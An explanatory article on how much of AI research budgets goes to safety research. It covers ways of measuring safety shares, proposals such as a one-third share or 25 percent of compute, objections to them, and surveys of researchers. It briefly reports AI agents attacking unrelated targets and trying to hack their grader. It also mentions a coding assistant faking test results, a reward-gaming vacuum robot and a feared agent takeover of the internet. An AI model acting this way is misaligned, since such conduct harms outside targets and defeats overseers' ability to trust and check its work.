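# Funding AI safety research as part of computer science and industry research budgets

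## What safety research is and who pays for computer science research

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause accidents, help people do harm, or act against their developers' intentions. Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do the same things better or more cheaply. Both draw on the same people, money and compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems), so anyone who sets an AI research budget also decides, deliberately or by default, how much of it goes to safety. Since about 2015, many AI researchers have argued that safety should be an ordinary part of these budgets in companies and universities.

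### Safety research, capability research and work that is both

Looking for a way to reach the same test scores with half the chips is capability research, while testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a dangerous chemical is safety research. The two need different kinds of evidence. Alignment research is the branch of safety research that tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), it has to demonstrate what nobody can make a system do, whereas mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do. One working demonstration is enough to establish a capability, but no number of passed tests quite establishes that a failure is impossible, so the 0.1 percent of cases that went wrong matter more than a score of 99.9 percent. A safety project therefore seldom has an obvious point at which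 spending can stop.

Plenty of research advances both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people preferred. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists the technique among methods for reducing harm, and developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. It also made chatbots much better at following instructions, which is a large part of why people pay for them. When safety research affects capabilities, or the reverse, the effect is called a spillover.

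Safety spending is hard to measure because some safety research also improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, and that any compute with a positive effect on capabilities be labeled "capabilities", even if it also improves safety. Under their rule, most work on human feedback is capability research, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini count it as safety research. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a precise definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, largely agree, and would rather count harmless work as capability research than classify capability research as something else. They prefer this because they want a rule for limiting capability research, and a company under such a limit would have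 a strong incentive to relabel its projects. Someone who only wanted to know how much useful safety work is being done might reasonably prefer to err in the other direction.

### Whether fairness, security and misuse count

People also disagree about where the field ends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad view, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They contrast their view with two narrower ones they find among safety researchers. One restricts the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, which covers hazard analysis and reliability testing but leaves out philosophical work and most proposals for governing AI. Even the broad view excludes a study of whether a government may legitimately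 hand a decision to a machine, because that study is about power and legitimacy more than harm.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety tradition to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines far more intelligent than people, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that restated the worry as five technical problems. Research on AI ethics developed separately, and *Mind the Gap!* treats AI security as a related field. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates safety from security more sharply, limiting safety to unintended harm in settings where nobody is attacking the system. Under that definition, stopping a user who wants help with a weapon is security work, but it counts as safety work if the definition of safety includes misuse.

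Every total depends on how safety research is defined. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company's disclosure, in which 64 percent of all compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to research with little effect on capabilities, and another 4 percent to classifiers, which are programs that watch for misuse. Customers and idle chips account for the rest. If all the research in the second category is safety research, safety takes 4 percent of the company's compute, or 8 percent if the classifiers count (though running a classifier is arguably an operating cost and not research). As a share of research compute alone, the same 4 percent becomes about 6 percent, so a critic and a defender of the company could honestly quote different figures.

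### Companies, public agencies and donors

In a company, management divides the money, staff and compute, and no outside reviewer has to approve the division. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes that a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable general-purpose models, has three competing uses for its chips: serving customers, developing stronger models and making those models safer. Chip time for safety has to come out of one of the other two. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use.

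Managers do answer to owners and directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. After the share sale, the co-founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. This unusual structure may well influence spending, but the duty to balance interests does not require the company to spend a set percentage of its budget on safety research.

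University researchers apply to public agencies for much of their money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, announces a funding opportunity and gives applicants at least 90 days to write a proposal. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on the agency's staff, usually sends each proposal to at least three outside experts. They judge it on intellectual merit and on "broader impacts", its possible benefit to society. The officer considers their reviews and the balance of the whole portfolio before making a recommendation, and a division director normally gives the final scientific approval. Because the reviewers only advise, a proposal they all rate "excellent" can still fail. Researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award they win.

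An agency therefore has the most influence over the amount of safety research at the start, when it decides which topics to invite proposals on and how much money to set aside for them. If it has not issued a call for safety research, a safety proposal has to compete in a general AI programme with proposals for making systems more capable.

Donors are foundations or rich individuals, and they pick their grantees. A donor may publish a call and consult outside experts, but usually no rule requires it. That freedom lets donors pay for work that no agency has a programme for and no company can sell, and stop when their interests or fortunes change. In practice, projects mix funding sources, which can make it hard to say who paid for a paper. A professor might support a doctoral student from a public grant and a postdoctoral researcher from a donor's gift, and run the experiments on compute that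 a company provided free.

### Shares of staff, compute and money

The safety share is the fraction of a stated total that goes to safety research, and it can differ a good deal between inputs such as staff and compute. For example, a company might have 1,000 researchers, each costing $400,000 a year, and 800 million chip-hours of research compute at $2 an hour. Its safety team might have 150 people and use 40 million chip-hours.

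| Input | All research | Safety research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 people | 150 people | 15% |
| Compute | 800 million chip-hours | 40 million chip-hours | 5% |
| Money | $2 billion | $140 million | 7% |

The money share is the average of the staff and compute shares, weighted by cost. Staff make up a fifth of this budget and compute four-fifths, so the money share is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 percent. If the company buys another 800 million chip-hours for capability research and changes nothing else, the staff share stays at 15 percent, the compute share halves to 2.5 percent, and the money share falls to about 3.9 percent, even though the safety team has as many people and chips as before.

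Real companies also spend heavily on compute. The research organisation Epoch AI examined the accounts of two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Minimax. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on compute for research and development and $72 million on staff. In the first three quarters, Minimax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, out of expenses of $9.7 billion, but gives no separate figure for staff. It based the Anthropic estimates on press reports of the company's projections and calls them somewhat speculative. The breakdown does not separate safety from other research at any of the three companies.

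The difference between inputs matters when reading companies' recent disclosures. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company cautioned that this share does not directly show its total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models (凤凰网, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). This is fair as arithmetic, but it is also the interpretation most favorable to the company, and only figures for staff and money could settle how large the total effort is. Compute does have the advantage of being, in Anthropic's words, "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

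### Externalities, public goods and three meanings of "integral"

Two ideas from economics help explain why a funder might spend less on safety than society as a whole would want. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. If a company releases a model that helps criminals break into hospitals' computers, much of the harm falls on the hospitals and their patients. A public good is something everyone can use once it exists, such as a published method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users. Each company is therefore tempted to let another pay for it.

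One common remedy is to make safety "an integral part" of the research budget. The phrase has at least three meanings, so people who endorse it may want quite different things.

Funding safety research as part of a budget can mean promising it a fixed percentage of a stated total. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for something similar in 2024, asking that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use combined. A fixed share grows with the budget. In Gan's model, a company's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent for safety doubles as well. But if safety research is loosely defined, a company can meet its target by relabelling projects it would have run anyway.

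It can also mean a safety requirement inside every project. A company might refuse to approve any new model without a plan for testing it, and a funding agency might ask every AI applicant how the proposed system could go wrong. The NSF already has a similar rule, its broader-impacts criterion, which applies to every proposal. Such a requirement spreads safety work across the whole budget, so the work may not appear in any safety total. A company where every engineer spends a tenth of the week looking for failures could report that none of its budget goes to safety. It is just as possible for every project to include a paragraph on safety that nobody acts on.

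The last meaning is a separate safety programme. In a company, this is a team with its own head, staff and compute, and at an agency, it is a funding call for safety research alone. Outsiders can see such a programme and work out what it costs. But management can also cut it quickly, and engineers elsewhere in the company may come to see safety as someone else's job.

A funder can combine these, for instance by guaranteeing a separate team a fixed share of compute. But an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, showing that every project needs safety testing doesn't show that a third of the budget should go to safety research.

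The main dates are these:

- 2015: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, awards the first large round of grants for AI safety research.
- 2016: several large technology companies found the Partnership on AI, a joint non-profit body.
- 2023: OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pledges 20 percent of the compute it has secured so far to work on aligning superintelligent AI.
- 2026: Anthropic publishes figures on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

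## Arguments for making safety an ordinary part of research budgets

### Russell's definition of success

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's best-known textbook, often compares AI research with civil engineering. He points out that civil engineers talk about building bridges, not "bridges that stay up", because a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has used the same comparison to argue that making AI reliable is part of making it work.

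Behind the comparison is an argument about what the field counts as success:

1. For most of its history, as Russell told CNN (2023), the field has called a system intelligent if its actions tend to achieve its objectives.
2. In real applications, people find it hard to specify those objectives completely and correctly. Russell expects this to make the field's standard approach untenable.
3. A system can therefore do very well by the field's definition and still do things that nobody wants.
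4. The field should not count such a system as a success.
5. So finding out how to make systems do what people want is part of AI research, and the same budgets should pay for it.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) illustrates the third step with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot's objective is to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can empty its bin onto the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly.

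The difficulty is in the last step, from what the field should count as success to what it should fund. Engineers can treat strength as an ordinary property of a bridge because earlier researchers worked out how loads and wind act on steel, often after a collapse. AI developers have no comparable body of knowledge, so telling every team to build safe systems would not show them how. Someone has to pay for that knowledge first, and that may well take a separate programme. Russell would rather change the main programme so that it builds machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. If the whole field worked on such machines, hardly any separate safety research would be left to count.

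### The 2015 open letter and the insurance argument

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter supporting research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and more than 8,000 people signed it. The priorities paper by Russell and colleagues describes the research the letter supported. They acted then because AI had begun to make money. Small gains in performance were worth large sums, which was attracting more investment. The field had so far worked "largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose", and they thought it should now aim to benefit society as well as improve capability.

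"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied a 2015 open letter, proposes much work that would be familiar to any computer scientist. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure the specification is the right one. Security keeps attackers from manipulating the system, and control lets people correct it after it starts running. The paper also covers unemployment, privacy and the law on autonomous weapons. People who signed the letter were therefore supporting a broad programme, and we can't tell from their signatures how much any of them would have spent on safety.

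The paper makes a separate argument for funding some safety research now on systems that might one day outperform people at most mental work. Few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of building such systems in the foreseeable future is negligible. A modest investment is worth making against a bad event whose chance is small but not negligible, as when people insure their houses.

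A little arithmetic helps to show how far this goes. Suppose a disaster would cost *L*, its probability is *p*, and research would remove a fraction *r* of that probability. Judged by expected losses alone, the research is worth its cost *c* if

*c* < *p* × *r* × *L*.

If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 percent probability, and research would remove a tenth of that risk (*r* = 0.1), it is worth spending up to $1 billion on the research. Home insurance has no equivalent of *r*, because the policy pays out however the fire started, while safety research might achieve nothing. The argument therefore needs some evidence that the research works, as well as a real chance of disaster. It also gives a sum of money rather than a share of the budget, so the limit is $1 billion whether the company's research budget is $2 billion or $200 billion.

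### Responsibility, access and lead time

The argument from responsibility is that whoever creates a risk for others should pay to reduce it. Developers keep much of the profit from AI, while much of the possible harm would fall on others, so developers should pay for safety research. Governments have accepted at least part of this argument. *Affirmative safety* (2024) recounts that governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 recognised that frontier developers have a responsibility to ensure the safety of their systems.

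*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers should carry the burden of proof for safety, as companies do in aviation and medical devices. They would write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will keep risks within acceptable limits. Regulators would set the limits and hold developers liable for claims that turned out to be false. A company under such a rule would have to fund whatever research its safety case required, so nobody would need to prescribe a percentage of its research budget.

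But companies can be responsible for paying for safety research without being responsible for doing it. A government could tax them and give the money to universities. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, should fund safety research. The argument also does not apply to public agencies, which did not create the risk. They need another reason to pay, such as that published safety research is a public good.

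A more practical argument concerns access. To study a frontier model's behavior, researchers need the model, enough compute for experiments, and sometimes access to the model's internal workings. Frontier companies hold the models and much of the compute, so they must either do the research themselves or give outsiders access. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports the claim that researchers need the models when he describes current ones as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that some safety research needs large amounts of compute in advance, to do the science, and some needs it later, to monitor models while they run.

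Companies can meet this demand without hiring safety researchers, because the AI Futures Project would let them donate compute to non-profit organisations. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA pledged $250 million worth of capacity on British cloud companies' machines to UK safety researchers over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Researchers with plenty of compute may still lack access to a company's unreleased models. Bengio and colleagues therefore want regulators to require companies to let external auditors examine their models' inner workings and retrain the models for tests.

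Bengio and colleagues rely most on the argument that safety research needs lead time. When they wrote, investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, and they thought systems able to outperform people in many critical areas might arrive within that decade or the next. The main safety problems needed dedicated research, and perhaps breakthroughs, as well as more compute. Societies had taken decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, which could be too slow for AI. Since preparing too early would do far less harm than being unprepared, the research should be funded well before the largest risks arrive.

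The case for funding safety research early depends on the research being slow. If a company could buy the knowledge it needed in six months, it would lose little by waiting until the danger was obvious. The authors don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, but they point out that few people had worked on many of them, which is a reason to expect some progress from more effort.

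### The call for a third

*Science* published the final version of the paper in May 2024. In it, 25 authors, including Russell, call on public funders as well as large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had issued a statement calling for the same fraction in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened that meeting and also co-wrote the *Science* paper, so the two documents are better counted as one appeal than as two independent judgments.

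The only reason the paper gives for the one-third fraction is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". The comparison is loose, because a third for safety leaves up to two-thirds for capability research. The rest of the paper describes serious risks, unsolved problems and a shortage of work on them. These are reasonable grounds for increasing spending, but not for choosing a third over a fifth or a half.

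Justifying a particular fraction requires estimates of how much risk the last dollar of safety research removes and what that dollar would achieve elsewhere. Economists have tried to work these out in formal models. Without such estimates, a third is an informed judgment that spending is far too low. The figure may still be useful because, unlike a call for "much more" spending, it gives a company or a minister a definite commitment to accept or refuse.

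Spending a third of research budgets on safety would also be a very large change. A company with a research budget of $2 billion that now spends $140 million on safety would have to spend $667 million, nearly five times as much. Not all of this would have to be new work, because the paper's list of research problems includes understanding models' inner workings, reducing bias, and defending against cyberattacks and influence campaigns. A company that already works on all of these is closer to a third than one that counts only alignment.

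Other proposals use different totals, so their percentages are easy to misread. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require companies to use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety. That is a share of all compute, including what serves customers. A second rule would reserve at least 70 percent for customers, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Safety would then take at least five-sixths of research compute, which is more demanding than a third.

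### Nuclear plants, drugs and aircraft

If nobody can derive the right share for safety from the risks of AI, the shares in other dangerous industries may be a guide. ptd (2026), a pseudonymous author on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses nuclear power this way in the post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ptd writes that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost, as a lower bound, and picks the midpoint, 25 percent.

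Under the post's proposal, the companies would have to reach 25 percent by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The author derives the threshold by comparing the damage from the Chernobyl disaster, about $700 billion, with that from the costliest AI-related attack so far, $3 billion to $6 billion. The gap is about seven or eight doublings. If danger doubles with every five ECI points, AI would reach the scale of Chernobyl 34 to 39 points above GPT-6 Astra, at a score between 203 and 208. The author calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and presents the proposal as a politically realistic first step that would not be enough on its own.

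The nuclear figure has weak support. One of the two documents the post cites for it is an appendix summarising vendors' answers to a questionnaire about the supply chain for small modular reactors, which are small nuclear plants that companies hope to build largely in factories. The appendix comes from a European project whose first designs were due to enter service around 2030 (SNETP (2022)). Most of these plants did not exist yet, so the vendors' answers are a poor guide to what safety has cost at existing plants.

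Even good accounts might not settle the matter. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that it is hard to separate the cost of nuclear regulation from the effects of bad management and design decisions. The share can also change quickly. According to the American Action Forum, another American think tank, US nuclear operators' capital spending on regulation rose from $629 million in 2006 to $2 billion in 2015, or from $9.6 million to $32.7 million per plant. These figures cover yearly spending on plants already in operation, so they don't show regulation's share of construction costs.

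A bigger problem is that the safety part of a plant's capital cost pays for things like containment buildings and backup cooling, which do a known job at one site. The nearest equivalent in an AI company is the compute that runs its misuse classifiers, which Dean and Larsen list separately from research. So even if the 20 to 30 percent figure were right, it would support spending on safeguards for finished models, but it would be weak evidence about a research budget.

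Drug development is a closer comparison, because much of its testing is research. In 2016 the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated that companies spent about $1,395 million for each approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed, and that $965 million of this, or 69 percent, went to clinical trials. Spending a third of an AI research budget on safety would be modest by comparison. But clinical trials also establish whether a drug works. The AI equivalent would include many of the tests that developers already run to see whether a new model is better than the last, and most of those are capability research.

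In aviation, regulators limit the risk and leave the budget to the manufacturer. The AI Futures Project cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer has to meet that limit whether proving it has done so takes 5 percent of the development budget or 50. The group would ideally regulate AI the same way, and gives 1 percent a month as an example of a limit on the risk of existential catastrophe. It admits that this limit is enormously high by aviation's standards, and that the method needs assessors whose estimates people can trust.

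None of these totals is comparable with an AI research budget, so they can't justify spending 25 percent or a third of one on safety. They do support the weaker claim that in industries where failures kill people, governments make companies pay for evidence of safety before selling their products, whatever share of their budgets that takes.

### Whether the work is premature

The best-known objection is that it is too early for safety research on very capable AI. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's deep learning team, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2024 that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control systems much smarter than people. The argument behind both jokes is that engineers make a technology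 safe by studying how it fails, and they can't do this before they know roughly how it will work.

Russell and colleagues had answered part of this in the priorities paper with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a good reply to anyone who is sure that powerful AI is far away, but a weaker one to Ng and LeCun's point about usefulness, because a physicist who believed in 1932 that nuclear energy was possible would still have struggled to design a safe reactor.

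Amodei thinks proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn about alignment risks, he writes, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He was writing about a pause, not research budgets, but if he is right, early funding buys less than the argument for giving safety research a long lead time suggests. But some early work has lasted, such as training from human feedback, which researchers developed on much weaker systems.

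By late 2026 the objection applied to much less of the field. Amodei describes an incident earlier that year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Developers can study failures like these directly. The objection still has some force against work on systems far beyond today's, because researchers have to guess at their design, and a funder could reasonably give that work a smaller share of the budget.

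### Whether customers already pay for safety

Another objection is that market pressure will make companies fund safety research without a quota. Customers want products that work, so a company whose models mislead users, leak data or delete files will lose business. On this view, a quota would only make companies spend money on work that nobody values. The priorities paper itself quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone can credibly make them safe.

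There is some evidence for this from inside the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and finds that those companies soon become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei runs a company that markets itself partly on safety, so the effect is probably weaker elsewhere. Even so, he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

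The usual reply to the objection that companies would fund safety research anyway is that customers pay only for safety they can notice and benefit from. A programmer whose coding assistant fakes its test results will complain or switch, so the developer will pay to fix the fault. If the same assistant helps a criminal attack someone else, the programmer loses nothing. Customers also can't see a failure that happens once in a million conversations, or one that will appear only in a later, more capable model. The objection is therefore right about much reliability research, but it gives no reason to expect enough work on harm to outsiders or on rare disasters. A rule about budgets would have to increase that work to make a difference.

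### Whether companies would relabel their projects

Proponents of reserving a fixed share of research budgets for safety know that companies might relabel projects to meet it. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find it very hard to tell which projects are really about safety, because much research serves both safety and other goals, and companies understand their own projects far better than a regulator could.

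The proposal would let a company count compute toward the safety minimum only if it published the results and, with limited exceptions, the code. A company that counted capability research as safety research would then pay the full cost of the work and share the benefit with every competitor. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capability research, and rise to 25 percent if the arrangement seemed to work.

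A company will not want to use its best production code in an experiment that it has to publish, so it may run its safety research on older or simpler systems, where the results matter less. The proposal lets researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold particular details. It also offers the alternative of a private safety budget, in which auditors check the purpose of the work and estimate how much any discoveries would improve the company's models.

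Dean and Larsen rely more on records. Companies would log every use of their chips and publish a summary, for instance every two weeks, describing about 30 projects drawn at random from those they had classed as something other than capability research. An outside auditor would check it. Misclassified compute is one of the two kinds of cheating that worry Dean and Larsen most, partly because it can happen without any intent to deceive. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That might be accurate enough for their main purpose, showing that capability research has fallen from around two-thirds of compute to a fifth. It is much less reassuring for a safety minimum of 5 percent, because a 6 percent error could be larger than the whole safety budget.

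The risk that companies will relabel other work as safety research is a strong objection to a spending percentage with no checks, but publication and audits would weaken it. Nobody has tried either safeguard on a frontier company under a binding rule.

### Whether money is enough without time

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always put a substantial part of its effort into studying and reducing risks, but that he had become convinced this was not enough. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The incident with OpenAI's agents showed that current models could be badly misaligned, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He argued that companies should slow capability research as well as pay for safety research,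 because safety researchers need time with each generation of models to find and fix what has gone wrong. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Giving safety a larger share of compute might itself slow AI progress by leaving less for capability research, but the slowdown may come too early. According to the AI Futures Project, holding capability research to a constant percentage of compute gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Extra time is more useful later, when the risks are greater and the models are good enough to help with safety work.

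Gan's model gives some reason to think money can do more than Amodei suggests. It starts with a company that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, and with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. If the company shifts compute from customers to safety, much of it early on, and leaves capability research at full speed, that chance falls to 51 percent. Gan also tested rules that allow slower capability research under the same limit on customers' losses, and the best of them lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

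The 75 percent figure is an assumption from a scenario, and 51 percent would still be a terrible risk. The comparison holds only if customers give up a fairly small part of their service (11.5 percent in the main case). If society were willing to give up more, slowing capability research would become the better way to fund additional safety work.

Amodei's argument depends most on how safety knowledge grows. If it comes mainly from experiments that need a lot of compute, a company can gain much of it quickly by spending more. If much of it accumulates without dedicated compute, for example as researchers watch models in use and argue about what they see, then extra chips add little and a slower pace helps more. Gan's model allows for both possibilities but does not establish which is true. Spending less on safety would not make sense in either case. Amodei complained that nobody knew what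 to do with the extra time from the pause proposed in 2023. In 2026 he proposes using the extra time for alignment research, which will need funding.

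## What surveys of researchers and the public say about safety spending

Surveys are a better guide to the field's views than the scientists' appeal for a third of research budgets to go to safety, which reflects only the views of those who chose to sign it. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences the same question about safety research. In October 2023, 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give it more priority.

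### The AI Impacts surveys

Respondents first read a definition of safety research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than improving what the systems can do. AI Impacts gave four examples: making algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term risks to human existence, proving mathematically that AI systems meet their specifications, and doing policy research on how the public can benefit most from AI. AI Impacts then asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and respondents could choose much less, less, about the same, more or much more.

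*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, which invited everyone with a 2015 paper at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group invited a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 round, which added four more publication venues and offered each participant $50. Because each participant saw a random selection of the questions, far fewer people answered this one than took the survey.

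| Round | Researchers invited | Response rate | Answers to this question | "More" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 21% | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 17% | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 15% | 1,329 | 70% |

(Published figures for the first two rounds differ by a point or so from one report to another.)

With samples of this size, chance could move the 2016 figure by about 8 points either way, the 2022 figure by 6 and the 2023 figure by 2 or 3. The rise between 2016 and 2022 is much too large to be due to chance, but researchers' views may not have changed at all between 2022 and 2023.

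Nearly all of the rise was in the share answering "much more", which went from 14 percent in 2016 to 33 percent in 2022. The share answering "more" was 35 percent in both years, while "about the same" fell from 38 percent to 20. The share wanting less safety research fell only slightly, from 13 percent to 11.

The 2022 round closed in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT does not explain this change. A 2019 survey also suggests an earlier change. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers, most of whom had papers at the 2018 NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey. When asked how much AI safety should be prioritized "relative to today", 68 percent wanted it prioritized more.

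The 2019 figure is not strictly comparable with the others because Zhang and colleagues used a new definition, which covered work to make AI more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what its operator intends. This includes a good deal of ordinary reliability work and does not explicitly exclude research aimed mainly at capability. Zhang and colleagues warn that the new definition may explain some of the increase since 2016. But it can't explain all of it, because AI Impacts got 68 percent in 2022 with the old definition.

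Another change of wording barely changed the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts gave half the respondents a fifth example of safety research, methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models. Researchers disagree about whether such work belongs to AI safety, so the example could have attracted some respondents and put off others.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, wrote in the group's October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods that a fourth round took place in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". The 2023 answers appear to be the latest available, and they are old for this field. The respondents had not seen AI agents attack real targets, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

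### The people who did not answer

About 85 percent of the researchers invited to take the survey in 2023 did not take part. If researchers who care about AI risk were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate support for safety research.

For nonresponse bias to overturn this result, support among those who didn't respond would have to be below about 46 percent, some 24 points lower than among respondents. Of those invited, 15 percent responded, and 70 percent of respondents wanted more safety research, so known supporters make up 10.5 percent of everyone invited. Total support would be below half only if supporters among the 85 percent who didn't respond made up less than 39.5 percent of everyone invited.

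A gap that wide seems unlikely, given how AI Impacts recruited. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and most people who opened the survey answered it. Only 10 percent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than people, and 55 percent thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

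AI Impacts also compared respondents by how much they had thought about those social impacts. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as respondents overall. This is reassuring about the extinction question, but AI Impacts does not report the same comparison for the question on safety research.

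A smaller bias is quite possible. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined the survey explain why, and 12 did. Two objected partly to how they expected the results to be used, such as in campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people are too few for an estimate, but researchers like these two probably favor safety research less than the average respondent does.

The surveys are least informative about the people closest to company budgets. In the 2023 survey, the share of respondents who worked in industry was 61 percent of the share among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as researchers in general. Zhang and colleagues also found that academics were more likely to respond. In the 2016 survey, 82 percent of respondents worked in academia. An academic who wants society to do more safety research may be hoping for new grants, while a manager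 at an AI company who wants the same might have to take chips from another team. We don't know whether the two groups answered differently, because the published results on this question don't separate respondents by employer.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for a lot of AI safety research, supported the 2016, 2019 and 2023 surveys. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it goes to participants as payments meant to reduce bias. Readers can judge the question for themselves from its published wording, which seems fair within its limits.

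### What "more" leaves open

None of these questions mentions money. To "prioritize" research could mean paying for it, or giving it more attention, prestige or space at conferences. AI Impacts also did not specify who should act, so respondents who wanted a large government programme and those who wanted companies to pay would both have answered "more".

The answers also depend on how much people believe is spent on safety now. Suppose one researcher thinks safety gets 1 percent of research spending and should get 3, while another thinks it gets 10 percent and that this is about right. The first answers "much more" and the second "about the same", although the second wants more than three times as much safety research. Few academics can know what companies spend, so many respondents must have been guessing. We therefore can't treat the 70 percent figure as support for spending a third of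 research budgets, or any other share, on safety.

The larger problem is that respondents did not have to give anything up. Most people will agree that society should do more of something useful if the only alternative is to do less of it. A harder question might be whether they would still want more safety research if the money came out of grants for their own work.

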